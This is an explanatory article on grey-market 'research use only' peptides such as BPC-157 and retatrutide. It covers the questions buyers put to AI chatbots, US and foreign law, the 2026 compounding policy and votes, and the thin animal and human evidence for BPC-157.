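# How AI systems handle questions about grey-market peptides sold as "not for human consumption"

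## What are grey-market peptides, and what do people ask AI about them?

Grey-market peptides are short chains of amino acids that vendors sell to the public outside licensed pharmacies, usually labelled "for research use only" or "not for human consumption". Buyers commonly inject them, hoping to heal an injury, lose weight, build muscle or slow ageing. The vials rarely come with instructions for use in people, so many buyers ask a chatbot. The chatbot then has to answer questions about a substance that usually has no approved dose, in a product that may not have been independently tested. AI systems also answer questions about approved medicines, including uses that the approved label does not cover, and it is unclear how much stricter they should be with peptides.

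### One word, very different drugs

A peptide is a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that is too short to count as a protein. The body constantly makes peptides and uses many of them as signals. *Peptides, explained*, a guide from the public-health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, describes one that prompts cells to absorb glucose and another that prompts the brain to release growth hormone. Chemists can copy or alter these chains to make drugs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved dozens of them, according to KFF Health News' *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them*.

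The stomach digests most peptides as it does the protein in a meal, so people inject them or spray them up the nose, as *The sloppification of peptides* (Stanley, 2026) explains. Pills, patches and creams exist too, but *What are injectable peptides and are they safe*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), describes injection as the main focus of do-it-yourself use. Fear of needles used to limit injection. A GP who spoke to the BBC, quoted in The Ethos' *The Peptide Gray Market Has a Serious ER Problem*, thinks the new weight-loss injections have "normalised" using a needle.

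Peptides include insulin, which has kept people with diabetes alive for a century, and semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic, which imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1. They also include retatrutide, an experimental drug from Eli Lilly that activates the receptors for GLP-1 and two other hormones. Eli Lilly's *What to know about retatrutide* (2026) states that no regulator in the world has approved it and that nobody can legally sell it for human use. Retatrutide has been tested in large human trials, and Eli Lilly's *Lilly's retatrutide delivered greater A1C reduction* (2026) announced good results from a sixth phase 3 trial, the late stage of testing that precedes an application for approval. The company plans to apply to the FDA in early 2027, as Geo News' *Eli Lilly retatrutide weight loss results* (2026) reports. The trial results may not apply to a grey-market vial labelled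 "retatrutide", because Lilly did not make it.

BPC-157, the best known of the "wellness" peptides, has nothing like that record in people. Undark's *How a Croatian Lab Spawned a Buzzy Peptide Now Popular With MAHA* traces it to the laboratory of Predrag Sikiric, a pharmacologist at the University of Zagreb. In 1992 he and 17 co-authors described a peptide that they had isolated from human gastric juice and named Body Protection Compound. The version on sale is synthetic and 15 amino acids long, as Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel Votes for Peptide Compounding List Despite Evidence Gaps* (2026) notes. Its origin is a little uncertain. A researcher in Taiwan who has also studied it told Undark that the sequence does not appear in the human genome, and that stomach microbes might produce it. Mondaq's *Compounded Peptides On The Loose* (2026) reports a more practical complaint from FDA scientists,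 that names such as "BPC-157" have no settled chemical form in the literature and different forms of a substance can behave quite differently.

People take BPC-157 mainly because it speeds the healing of tendons, ligaments and muscle in rodents. One user told Undark that he took it for severe chronic pain from a joint condition for which doctors had little to offer, and that the pain went away. A weightlifter told KFF Health News that he took it hoping to advance in his sport, but felt horrible after three days of using it as a nasal spray and then had fatigue and anxiety for months. Neither account establishes that the drug caused these effects. Social pressure also plays a part. Ezra Marcus, a journalist who investigated the trade, said in an interview on the website of BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, that many users had seen people around them getting fitter or looking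 younger and felt "a sense of trying to keep up".

The research-use label also appears on products that are not peptides. The usual example is selective androgen receptor modulators (SARMs), which act on the same receptor as testosterone. Buyers do not always distinguish these products from peptides. Capital Current's *Fitness influencers promote risky unproven fitness products called peptides online* describes a teenager whose gym coach steered him to MK-677, a non-peptide growth-hormone stimulant that people often group with peptides.

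### Approved, off-label, unapproved, compounded

An approved drug is one that a regulator has judged safe and effective enough for a stated use, such as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes. Off-label use means taking an approved drug for a condition, at a dose or in a patient group that its label does not cover, as when a doctor prescribes Ozempic for weight loss to someone without diabetes. There may be less evidence for the off-label use, but the drug still comes from the same factory and has the same known contents.

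An unapproved drug is a substance that people use as a medicine in a country where no regulator has approved it for any use. BPC-157 is a clear example in the United States. Approval varies by country. Thymosin alpha 1, another popular peptide, is unapproved in the United States, but many other countries have approved it, mainly for hepatitis B and C.

In compounding, a pharmacy prepares a medicine from raw ingredients. An ordinary use is making a liquid for a patient who cannot swallow the standard pill. Many Americans have encountered compounding through weight-loss drugs. Science News' *A shadowy market for weight-loss drugs has emerged online* shows a woman with a vial of compounded tirzepatide, a relative of semaglutide, that she got by prescription through a telehealth company. National Law Review's *Tiny Chains, Big Changes?* (2026) explains that compounded products need no approval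 before sale if they meet the conditions of section 503A of US drug law. The FDA has therefore not reviewed the finished vial, even where it has approved another product with the same ingredient.

Pharmacies can also compound unapproved substances. On 28 October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would not act against pharmacies that compound BPC-157 and five other peptides, provided they meet a list of conditions. National Law Review's *HHS Announces Limited Enforcement Discretion for Compounding of Six Peptides* (2026) stresses that this is not approval. The policy means that an American who asks a chatbot about "my BPC-157" may have a vial from a licensed pharmacy or from a website, and the chatbot can't tell which from the drug's name.

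### From the factory to the needle

Manufacturers in China synthesise many grey-market peptides. According to US customs data cited by The Ethos, the US imported $328 million of hormone and peptide compounds from China in the first three quarters of 2025, double the $164 million of a year earlier. That category includes more than grey-market products, so the doubling is better evidence of growth in the grey market than of its size.

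From there the vial usually goes to a wholesaler with a website. Luke Turnock, a criminologist at the University of Lincoln who studies enhancement drugs, told Undark that gym-goers first ordered directly from Chinese laboratories, and that as demand grew, wholesalers in Britain, and probably in the United States, began importing peptides and selling them online. They use the research-use label to try to exploit a perceived legal loophole. Some buyers still order directly from China. Marcus paid a Chinese factory $150 in Bitcoin and two weeks later received six months' worth of what the seller called retatrutide, without a prescription or any questions about his health.

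The buyer receives a powder, dissolves it in sterile liquid (a step called reconstitution), draws some into a syringe and injects it. A school employee in Michigan told KFF Health News that she had bought a syringe and a product clearly labelled as not for human use, and "injected this in my kitchen". If something goes wrong, the buyer may not be able to reach the seller. When KFF Health News tried to contact one vendor, its emails went unanswered and the listed address was a shared office, where a receptionist said the company was not registered.

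Before an approved medicine is sold, a regulator examines the trials and the manufacturing. A prescriber asks about the patient's other illnesses and medicines, decides whether the drug is suitable, chooses the dose and sees the patient again. A pharmacist checks the prescription, supplies a product of known strength and explains how to use it. Compounded peptides still involve a prescriber and a pharmacist, but no regulator reviews the finished product. For compounded peptides, the HHS policy also requires that the raw peptide come from an FDA-registered facility with a valid certificate of analysis (a laboratory report on a sample), that the original manufacturer follow good manufacturing practice, and that the pharmacy report serious reactions to the FDA. Grey-market peptides can be bought without any of these checks.

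These checks sometimes fail. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now directs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, told KFF Health News that oversight of compounding pharmacies is often lax and that inspectors have cited some of these pharmacies for contamination. But a pharmacy can lose its licence, and someone has at least asked whether the patient should be taking the drug.

### Five kinds of question

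Buyers have no prescriber or pharmacist, so they ask a chatbot most of the questions those two would have handled, as well as how to find a seller. These questions fall into five kinds.

| Kind of question | Sample wording | What a sound answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence shows | "Has anyone tested BPC-157 on tendon injuries in people, or only in rats?" | Published studies and their quality |
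| How much to take | "What's a sensible starting dose of BPC-157 for a bad shoulder?" | Human dose-finding trials and the person's health |
| How to measure and inject it | "I've already settled on an amount. How do I work out where that comes to on an insulin syringe?" | Arithmetic, sterile technique and the true contents of the vial |
| Where to buy it | "Which sites sell retatrutide that really is retatrutide?" | Reliable knowledge of suppliers and of the law |
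| What to do about a reaction | "I injected yesterday and one side of my face is numb. Do I need a hospital?" | The symptoms and how urgent they are |

Real messages combine several kinds of questions. TVOvermind's *People Are Injecting First And Asking Questions Later* quotes a Reddit user who had seen a daily amount for BPC-157 and a companion peptide online. The user asked whether it was a good starting dose, whether the first injection should be smaller, and how many units it would be on an insulin needle. The only relevant reply came from someone who gave their own dose, and the user apparently assumed it was right for them too.

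Both halves of that post are dosing questions, but they need different knowledge. Choosing an amount requires knowing how human bodies respond to different amounts, and for BPC-157 that knowledge barely exists. "You can't just make up what dose to take," the cell biologist Paul Knoepfler says in NPR's *Influencers are promoting peptides for better health. What does the science say?* (2026). Measuring a chosen amount takes division and unit conversion. Dividing the weight of the powder by the volume of liquid gives the concentration, which determines how much liquid contains the chosen amount. This calculation has a right answer, but people get it badly wrong. Science News describes a man who injected 20 times the correct dose of semaglutide because he had misunderstood the instructions. With a grey-market vial, even a correct calculation depends on the seller's word for how much the powder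 weighs.

Sourcing questions include requests to find a supplier or check one ("Does this certificate of analysis look genuine?"). People may ask a chatbot about reactions partly because they are embarrassed to ask anyone else. The Michigan woman feared being judged. The weightlifter first sought help on Reddit, where enthusiasts are often sceptical of posts about reactions and blame contamination, misuse or an earlier illness.

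### How many people ask, and the Sunlight survey

The most widely repeated figure on AI use comes from *Buying Outside the Pharmacy* (2026), a press release about a survey of what Sunlight calls 1,000 US peptide users. In the survey, 75.5% of users had asked ChatGPT or another AI tool for dosing or mixing instructions. The share was 78.8% among those who had told their doctor about their peptide use. The survey also found that 16% of users had gone to an emergency room or urgent care for a reaction to a peptide, compared with 45% of those who had bought through Telegram, WhatsApp or social media.

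Sunlight is a telehealth company whose platform offers peptides and compounded GLP-1 drugs on prescription, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that buying elsewhere is dangerous. It ran the survey in May 2026 on Pollfish, an online platform that reaches people largely through mobile apps. Respondents had to pass an attention check, but they were not a random sample of peptide users. The 1,000 respondents were adults who "use, have purchased, or are considering" peptides, and only the 518 who had used or bought them answered the questions about outcomes.

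In a July 2026 telephone poll of 1,000 randomly selected adults, 5% said that someone in their household had used a compounded peptide in the past three years, according to Peppies' *Americans Want FDA to End Peptide Roulette, New National Poll Finds* (2026). The question did not cover grey-market vials, and Peppies is not a neutral sponsor either, because it hopes to become a peptide brand if the law allows. In Sermo's *Barometer 45*, a survey by a physicians' network, 48% of physicians said that patients had disclosed using unapproved products in the past year.

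Sunlight counted both prescribed and compounded GLP-1 drugs as "peptides", according to EMARKETER's *1 in 7 peptide users buy from social media sellers*, and 62% of users had obtained theirs from a doctor or other licensed provider. In the 75.5% figure, a patient who asks how to read the syringe that came with her prescribed semaglutide therefore counts the same as a man who asks a chatbot to pick his dose of BPC-157. The figure supports the claim that people routinely take peptide questions to AI, but it doesn't show how many of those questions concerned grey-market products, or how many were requests for a dose rather than for help measuring one.

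The 45% figure is based on a small group: social-media buyers made up 14.5% of the 518 users, or about 75 people, of whom about 34 account for the 45%. Even a true random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The gap is still too wide to be explained by chance. Among users who weren't social-media buyers, the rate was about 11%, so the contrast is, if anything, sharper than it appears in the release.

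The gap does not show that the sellers' products caused the visits. The shares for each buying channel in the survey add up to over 150%, so many people used more than one, and the published results do not link visits to particular vials. Someone who bought one peptide on Telegram and had another on prescription might have reacted to either. People who buy through social media may also take more products at once, take larger amounts, or have been in worse health already. The visits are self-reported, and urgent care for nausea counts the same as an emergency admission. Sunlight's medical adviser suggests in the release that emergency doctors are often managing contamination rather than a dosing error. This may be true, but the release includes no diagnoses or vial tests to support it.

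## What does the law allow, and what does the label change?

In the United States, a vial of BPC-157 is legally a drug if the seller intends people to take it, whatever the label says. Selling that vial is illegal because the FDA has never approved a drug that contains BPC-157. Neither owning it nor injecting oneself with it is a federal crime. Federal law still does not authorize pharmacies to compound BPC-157, but HHS does not intend to act against those that meet its conditions. The rules are clearer than the common phrase "legal grey area" suggests, and most of the uncertainty is about when regulators will enforce them.

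### How a "research chemical" becomes a drug

US law defines a drug mainly by its purpose. The definition covers articles intended to treat, cure or prevent disease, and articles other than food intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. A powder sold for building muscle is therefore a drug even if the seller never mentions an illness. In July 2026, FDA staff showed the agency's outside advisers similar wording, taken from the definition of an active ingredient, in a set of slides that opens with *FDA Introductory Remarks* (Lash, 2026).

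Under the intended-use doctrine, a peptide's legal status depends on the use its seller intends, so it can differ from one sale to another. The seller's private thoughts don't settle what that use is, because an FDA regulation lets officials infer it from the seller's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of the sale. Suppose a website prints "not for human consumption" on a vial, says on the product page that the peptide heals tendons, and offers syringes at the checkout. The FDA can treat the page and the syringes as better evidence than the label. If a chemical supplier sells the same peptide to a university laboratory for an experiment on cells, that sale does not involve a drug for human use.

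The research-use label comes from FDA rules that allow suppliers to ship unapproved drugs for test-tube experiments or studies in laboratory animals, provided the package warns that the contents are not for use in humans. The label alone does not qualify a shipment for this exemption, because the supplier must also take reasonable care to establish that the buyer regularly does such work and will use the shipment for it. A website that sells single vials to anyone with a payment card would struggle to show that it had done this.

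### Why the vial comes without a dose

Sellers who rely on the research-use label leave out instructions for injecting people, because these would be about the clearest evidence that they meant people to inject the product. They may sell a powder in an amount suited to a person, in a vial that works with a syringe, without saying how much to take.

A drug's labelling must also carry adequate directions for use, meaning directions that would let an ordinary person use it safely for its intended purpose. A drug without them is "misbranded", which is an offence in itself. Printing directions would help prove that the product is an unapproved drug, so sellers omit them to preserve the argument that it was never a drug. But if the FDA proves the intended use from the seller's website, the omission becomes a further violation.

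A buyer can therefore infer very little about the drug from the missing dose. It doesn't show that the seller considers the product dangerous, or that the seller knows the right dose and is withholding it. Nobody has established a right dose for BPC-157. A buyer who asks a chatbot how much to inject is asking for information that the seller had a legal reason to leave out.

Compounded drugs can also come without full instructions, though for a different reason. Lash, who heads the FDA's compounding office, reminded the advisers that pharmacies working under section 503A don't have to supply a label explaining how to use the drug. But a prescriber has chosen the dose, and the patient can phone the pharmacy.

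### Selling, compounding, possessing and injecting

The question "Is BPC-157 legal?" has no single answer, because the law treats these four acts differently.

Federal law prohibits selling BPC-157 for people to take because it is a new drug without FDA approval. A company may not ship such a drug across state lines, even if the vial contains exactly what is listed on its label.

Compounding has its own rules, which have changed more since 2023 than any other part of the law. BPC-157 does not meet section 503A's condition on the raw ingredient.

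Federal drug-approval law applies mostly to makers and sellers, not to people who possess a drug. BPC-157 is not a federally controlled substance, unlike anabolic steroids, which are a crime to possess without a prescription. Importing is riskier than possessing, since the FDA can stop an unapproved drug at the border even when it is for the buyer's own use. The journalist Ezra Marcus, who ordered directly from a Chinese factory, could have had his package stopped without facing any charge.

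No federal law forbids an adult to inject himself with BPC-157. But state law decides who may practise medicine, and a coach or salon owner who injects someone else may break it. Sports authorities treat both BPC-157 and TB-500, another peptide that people take for injuries, as doping substances, according to AP's *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's effort to ease peptides access*, so an athlete who uses them can lose a career without committing a crime.

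### The 503A process and the 2023 restriction

Section 503A exempts compounded drugs from the requirements for FDA approval, adequate directions for use, and good manufacturing practice (the quality rules for drug factories). A briefing document from the FDA (2026) explains which raw ingredients qualify. If an ingredient has a quality standard in the United States Pharmacopeia or the National Formulary, it must meet that standard. If it has none, it must be a component of an approved drug or appear on the 503A Bulks List. BPC-157 has no such standard and is not in any approved drug, so it qualifies only if it is on the list.

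The FDA can add a substance to the list only by regulation, after consulting an advisory committee. It weighs how well chemists can characterise the substance, how safe it is, what evidence there is that it works, and how pharmacies have used it. The process is slow, and Snow and Palmer (2026), in *FDA's Pep(tide) Rally! What Compounders and Industry Need to Know*, count only about ten substances for which the agency has finished making rules.

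Because of this delay, the FDA sorted the nominated substances into interim categories. Category 1 holds substances under evaluation, Category 2 holds those that raise significant safety concerns, and Category 3 holds those whose nominations lacked adequate support. The FDA generally does not act against pharmacies that use Category 1 substances. According to National Law Review, this leniency does not extend to the other two categories. Category 1 is separate from the Bulks List, although lawyers and journalists sometimes use the two names interchangeably.

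In September 2023 the FDA put BPC-157 and more than a dozen other peptides into Category 2, citing the risks of immune reactions and impurities, and the shortage of human data. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has since called the move illegal. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the peptides posed no safety risk and that the ban had created a black market with very poor ingredients, according to *FDA considers adding a dozen peptides to its bulk drug compounding list* (Eglovitch, 2026).

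Kennedy and many others describe the aim as restoring access that the FDA took away. Snow and Palmer object that there was no lawful access to restore, because these peptides had never been in Category 1. They are right about the law, but the 2023 decision could still have had a practical effect, since some pharmacies had compounded the peptides anyway, and Snow and Palmer themselves think the decision probably redirected demand without reducing it.

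### What changed in April 2026

In April 2026 the FDA removed BPC-157 from Category 2 because the organisations that had nominated it withdrew their nominations, according to the agency's *Bulk Drug Substances Nominated for Use in Compounding Under Section 503A* (2026, updated 22 April). Some headlines made this sound like a step close to legalisation, but the agency did not announce that it had changed its mind about safety. The document does not list BPC-157 in Category 1 either, so the peptide left the warning category without entering the one the FDA treats more leniently.

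The nominators gave no reason for withdrawing. In *PEPTIDE-L WAVE! PCAC Approves Four Bulk Drug Substances for the 503A List*, Palmer, Snow and Bass (2026), lawyers who follow the field closely, suspect that the nominators wanted to avoid tying the peptides to the particular medical uses in their paperwork. The FDA continued the review on its own initiative and sent seven peptides to its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee.

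### The votes of 23 and 24 July 2026

FDA staff recommended against all seven peptides, but the committee backed six. The first day's votes below come from Palmer and colleagues, and the second day's come from Eglovitch (2026), *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*.

| Peptide | Use under review | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 8 | 6 | 1 |
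| KPV | Wound healing, inflammatory conditions | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| MOTS-c | Obesity, osteoporosis | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Semax | Reduced blood flow to the brain, migraine, facial nerve pain | 8 | 5 | not reported |
| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, insomnia, narcolepsy | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The committee considered BPC-157 as a treatment for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, but most grey-market buyers want it for tendons and muscles. This difference would matter little if BPC-157 were listed. Lash told the committee that pharmacies may compound a listed substance for any use and in any form unless the FDA writes a limit into the entry.

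The staff first objected that it was unclear which form of BPC-157 was at issue. BPC-157 exists as a plain peptide, which chemists call the free base, and as an acetate salt. US law treats them as separate ingredients, and listing one would not permit the other. The staff's slides show that both withdrawn nominations used the registry code for the free base but included a certificate of analysis for the acetate. Many published studies do not make clear which form the researchers used. The staff also found too little evidence from people to judge safety or benefit.

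Supporters on the committee argued mainly that people were already injecting these peptides from the grey market, and that a prescription and a pharmacy product would be better for them. David Pope, a pharmacist on the committee, said a physician and a pharmacist could judge whether the risk was right for a patient. Opponents answered that patients would mistake a listing for FDA approval, and that companies would have no reason to pay for proper trials of a drug that pharmacies could already sell. Shabbir Imber Safdar of the Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, doubted that the FDA had the resources to enforce the safeguards supporters proposed.

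The grey-market argument is a serious point about public health, but it fits the legal test poorly because demand is not among the four factors the FDA must weigh. National Law Review points out that opponents could use the members' own remarks in court to argue that a listing based on demand was arbitrary.

People also dispute whether the committee was impartial. Snow and Palmer noted that it had only three voting members and no chair in April. In July, 15 people voted or abstained on BPC-157. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr. Cleared 6 Unproven Peptides for Pharmacies*, several members had joined only weeks earlier, and the Associated Press found that at least seven of the panel's doctors and pharmacists had financial ties to the peptide industry. Steinzor (2026) reports in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* that the Partnership for Safe Medicines has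 petitioned the FDA to disregard the votes, alleging that the government formed the committee in breach of federal laws on advisory committees and ethics.

Those are allegations, and a financial link does not prove that a member voted because of it. Clinicians who know the peptides well may also be more likely to have earned money from them. But one changed vote on BPC-157 would have produced a tie, so it is hard to treat the result as a settled expert view.

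The advisory committee's vote did not change the law, so it gave pharmacies no new right to compound BPC-157. The FDA must then decide whether to accept the committee's advice, publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and issue a final regulation, which can take more than a year. The agency has gone against this committee at least once before.

### A promise not to enforce

HHS first wanted the FDA to write a regulation adding the peptides to the Bulks List, according to AP, which spoke to six unnamed people familiar with the work. FDA officials warned that their scientists had major safety concerns and would not support the regulation. HHS then turned to a policy of enforcement discretion, in which the government leaves a rule in place but announces that it does not intend to enforce it against certain people.

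The result was HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), published on 30 October in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice was signed by Kennedy and came from HHS rather than the FDA. The policy applies to the six peptides that the committee backed, and it does not bind HHS. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains that the policy ends for each peptide once the FDA makes a rule listing that peptide or declining to list it. HHS can also withdraw the policy sooner.

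National Law Review's *HHS Draws New Lines for Peptide Compounding* reports that, under the policy, pharmacies may make BPC-157 only as the acetate, and only for injection under the skin or into muscle, for swallowing or for use on the skin. The policy excludes nasal sprays and any product that combines two of the peptides, such as the popular mixture of BPC-157 and TB-500 that influencers call the "Wolverine stack". It also doesn't protect the larger compounding plants known as outsourcing facilities.

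The FDA has no power to make 503A pharmacies report serious reactions, so HHS has made reporting a condition of leniency. A pharmacy that does not report loses the assurance that the government will not take action against it.

States can still refuse. On 18 November, Kentucky's pharmacy board voted to keep enforcing its own rules and told pharmacies not to dispense or ship the six peptides to anyone in the state, according to Money Talks News. In Texas, at least one pharmacy has started to supply them. Its owner, Douglas, discloses his financial interest in *People are injecting 'research use only' peptides from random websites* (2026), where he argues that traceable ingredients make an existing market safer.

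The policy changes nothing for vials sold as research chemicals. HHS presents it as a way to draw buyers away from them, and whether it will do so depends partly on price. National Law Review found platforms advertising peptides from $109 a month, while Marcus paid $150 for what the seller called six months of retatrutide. The comparison is rough because these are different drugs, but a gap that large gives many buyers a reason to keep buying the vials. Supply may also be short. The head of one Florida compounding company says in KJZZ's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026) that he doubts all the eligible pharmacies in the country together could meet demand.

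The FDA had not made a decision in the weeks after the policy appeared. Legal 500's *Peptides At A Crossroads* (2026), dated 4 November, found no proposed or final rule, and on 23 November Mintz described FDA rulemaking as still to come. The committee is due to review five more peptides by the end of February 2027.

### Enforcement against sellers

The FDA usually begins with a warning letter, which describes the violations and asks the company to correct them. In December 2024 it sent one to an online seller that labelled its semaglutide, tirzepatide and retatrutide for research use. The agency applied the intended-use doctrine and concluded from claims on the seller's website about the drugs' effects on the body that the products were unapproved drugs for human use, despite the label.

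A warning letter carries no penalty, and a seller can close one website and open another. Prosecution is rarer and much more serious. In 2020 a compounding pharmacy in Kentucky pleaded guilty to distributing unapproved drugs, including BPC-157, and agreed to forfeit about $1.8 million. The plea came three years before the FDA put BPC-157 into Category 2, which supports Snow and Palmer's view that compounding it was already unlawful. An enforcement case in July 2026 ended in a 70-month prison sentence.

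Legal 500 reports that the FDA has stepped up action against research-use sellers since August 2026. Many still trade openly, mostly because the agency brings few cases compared with the number of sellers. Buyers may mistake this open trade for a sign that the business is legal.

### Other countries

New Zealand and Australia rely on prescription schedules. In New Zealand, peptides of this kind have had prescription status since December 2025. Australia's national schedule names BPC-157 as a prescription-only medicine, and an Australian who imports such a medicine for personal use generally needs a prescription. When a schedule names the substance, a seller has less to gain from arguing about the label. Prescription status controls who may supply a substance, but it does not mean that a regulator has approved it or found that it works.

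The United Kingdom's approach is closer to the American one. A product counts as a medicine there if the seller presents it as treating or preventing disease, or if people use it to change how the body works through a drug-like action. Selling an unlicensed medicine to the public is generally an offence, but having one for personal use generally is not, unless it is also a controlled drug. Doctors can prescribe unlicensed medicines for a patient's special needs, but they take responsibility for doing so.

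In Canada, a company needs authorisation from Health Canada, the national regulator, before it sells a drug, and whether a product legally counts as a drug again depends on how the seller represents it. Health Canada has seized unauthorised injectable peptides and warned the public about them. None of the four countries treats the words "for research use only" as permission to sell an unapproved drug for people to inject. They differ more in how they treat buyers, so a chatbot that describes only US law may mislead someone in Sydney or Auckland about importing peptides.

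### How the law treats off-label prescribing

Off-label prescribing is legal in the United States. The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell and for which uses they may promote them, while the states regulate doctors. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, a doctor may generally prescribe it for another if they judge this right for the patient. The doctor does not need FDA permission and does not have to show that a trial supports the new use. A patient who is harmed can still sue, and a state medical board can discipline a doctor for careless prescribing.

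Manufacturers have much less freedom. A company that promotes its drug for an unapproved use risks prosecution, because the promotion is evidence of a new intended use for which the label gives no adequate directions. Courts have put some limits on these prosecutions. In 2012, on free-speech grounds, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had talked about off-label uses. Under FDA rules, a company also does not create a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors prescribe its drug off-label. That rule is little help to a grey-market seller, because its product has no approved use.

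Doctors are usually free to prescribe approved drugs off-label, but Congress has made at least one exception that matters to people who buy peptides. It is a crime to distribute human growth hormone, an approved drug, for a use the government has not authorised, so a clinic that supplies it for bodybuilding or anti-ageing cannot rely on that freedom.

That freedom is also limited to approved products, which buyers may not realize. The FDA approves a particular company's product, including its factory, strength and label, rather than the molecule in general. Someone who injects semaglutide powder from a research-chemical website is therefore using an unapproved drug, not taking Ozempic off-label. A doctor who prescribes compounded BPC-157 is not prescribing off-label either, because BPC-157 has no approved label.

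## What is known about these compounds in people?

Researchers have reported giving BPC-157 to about 80 people. Roughly 50 of them received it as an enema, which put little or none of it into the bloodstream. None had it injected under the skin, the usual method for people who inject it at home. Much more evidence comes from animals and is mostly favourable, but a single research group produced the bulk of it. Retatrutide is also unapproved, but researchers have tested it in large human trials.

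### What the animal studies found

According to *BPC-157 as an Investigational Peptide Therapeutic* (Mateescu, Gavrilescu and colleagues, 2026), BPC-157 got its number because it was the 157th candidate in a screening programme that Predrag Sikiric's group ran at the University of Zagreb in the early 1990s. Since then, studies in rats, mice and rabbits have reported faster healing of cut tendons, torn ligaments, crushed muscle, burns, broken bone and damaged gut.

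In a typical experiment from 2008, the Zagreb group surgically opened a passage between the colon and the skin in rats and began giving them BPC-157 half an hour later. From the third day, the openings in treated rats were about 40% smaller than those in untreated rats, and by day 28 they appeared to have closed. FDA staff advised caution because the group had published no microscopic examination of the tissue. It was also unclear whether the peptide would work if treatment began later, as it would for someone whose shoulder has hurt for a year. In many of the animal studies, researchers gave BPC-157 just before or just after the injury.

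Several explanations for these effects have some laboratory support. BPC-157 appears to activate VEGFR2, a receptor that the growth factor VEGF acts on to make new blood vessels grow. It also affects nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels, and switches on Egr-1, a gene that helps start tissue repair. In tendon cells, it increases the number of growth hormone receptors. But nobody has found the molecule that BPC-157 binds to, so these may all be effects of an earlier, unidentified step.

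It is also unclear why the peptide's reported benefits last for days or weeks when half of an intravenous dose leaves the blood in about 15 minutes in rats and 5 minutes in dogs. Mateescu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a brief exposure starts a repair process that continues by itself. This is plausible, but no one has tested it directly in living animals over the time that healing takes.

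### How much comes from one group

Józwiak, Bauer and colleagues searched PubMed in May 2025 and found more than 190 articles on BPC-157 (*Reply to Sikiric et al. BPC 157 Therapy*, 2025). Sikiric or his Zagreb colleague Sven Seiwerth was first or senior author of over 80% of them.

This does not show that the results are wrong, since a group that discovers a compound often studies it more than anyone else. But a flaw in how one laboratory assigns animals to treatments or measures wounds can recur in every paper, and a hundred consistent results may then be little stronger as evidence than one. Among outside laboratories, a Taiwanese group studied tendon cells and blood vessels, and a group in Xi'an, China, measured how rats and dogs absorb and eliminate the peptide. These studies support parts of the proposed mechanism, but they do not replace independent repeats of the main healing experiments.

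Newer animal studies have some of the same limits. *BPC 157 in Rodent Ischemia–Reperfusion Injury* (Demirtaş, 2026) reviews six rodent studies of the damage that occurs when blood returns to tissue that was cut off from it. In a 2026 study of rats' legs, BPC-157 improved blood markers and how the muscle looked under a microscope, but the researchers did not test whether the rats walked better or had stronger legs.

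Reviewers also disagree about what the animal safety data show. The main evidence comes from toxicology experiments in which researchers injected rats and dogs daily for 28 days. *From Regeneration to Analgesia* (Yuan, Demers and colleagues, 2026) summarises the animal research as showing no significant adverse effects beyond mild local irritation. FDA staff looked at the same experiments and found possible warning signs: changes in blood clotting, and raised levels of a liver enzyme, glucose and fats in the blood. Clotting time shortened in rats and lengthened in dogs, so chance may explain some of these changes. Longer studies could settle the matter, but the staff found none.

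The same experiments found no damage to genes and no malformations in the offspring of treated rats. Józwiak, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Multifunctionality and Possible Medical Application of the BPC 157 Peptide*, also mention that injections in water or saline have caused pain or tissue death, but they do not say how often.

### The five human studies

FDA staff found five clinical studies. The table combines their summaries with the outcomes that Yuan and colleagues report for the three most recent.

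| Participants | Design | Route | Duration or follow-up | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 healthy men, 24 of them given BPC-157 (2002–2003) | Placebo-controlled | Enema | One dose, a week's break, then seven daily doses | Headache and flatulence, with no obvious difference from placebo |
| 53 people with ulcerative colitis, about 26 of them given BPC-157 (2005) | Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled | Enema | Two weeks of treatment; later follow-up not reported | No clear advantage over placebo |
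| 17 people with knee pain (2021) | Review of clinic records, no control group | Injection into the joint | Varied; more than six months for some | 14 of the 16 people contacted reported improvement |
| 12 women with interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition (2024) | No control group | Injection into the bladder wall | One procedure; FDA summary gives no follow-up period | 10 reported complete relief and 2 rated it at 80% |
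| 2 healthy adults (2025) | No control group | Infusion into a vein | Three days | No adverse effects reported |

Only the colitis study provides much evidence about whether BPC-157 works. Pliva, a Croatian drug company, had been developing the peptide under the code name PL 14736 as a possible treatment for inflammatory bowel disease. Researchers scored each patient on an index that combined symptoms with laboratory and tissue findings. Scores improved by 3.2 points on BPC-157 and by 1.6 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.8 points in favour of BPC-157 to 1.6 points in favour of placebo, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The researchers published the trial only as a conference abstract, which did not clearly define the index, and no larger trial followed.

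Patients on placebo improved by half as much as those on the drug, which is a good reason to be careful with the knee and bladder results. Pain often varies, people tend to seek treatment when it is at its worst, and an injection from a hopeful doctor can make them feel better. Ten of 12 women reported complete relief, which is striking enough to justify a controlled trial, but without a placebo group we can't tell how many would have improved after an injection of salt water.

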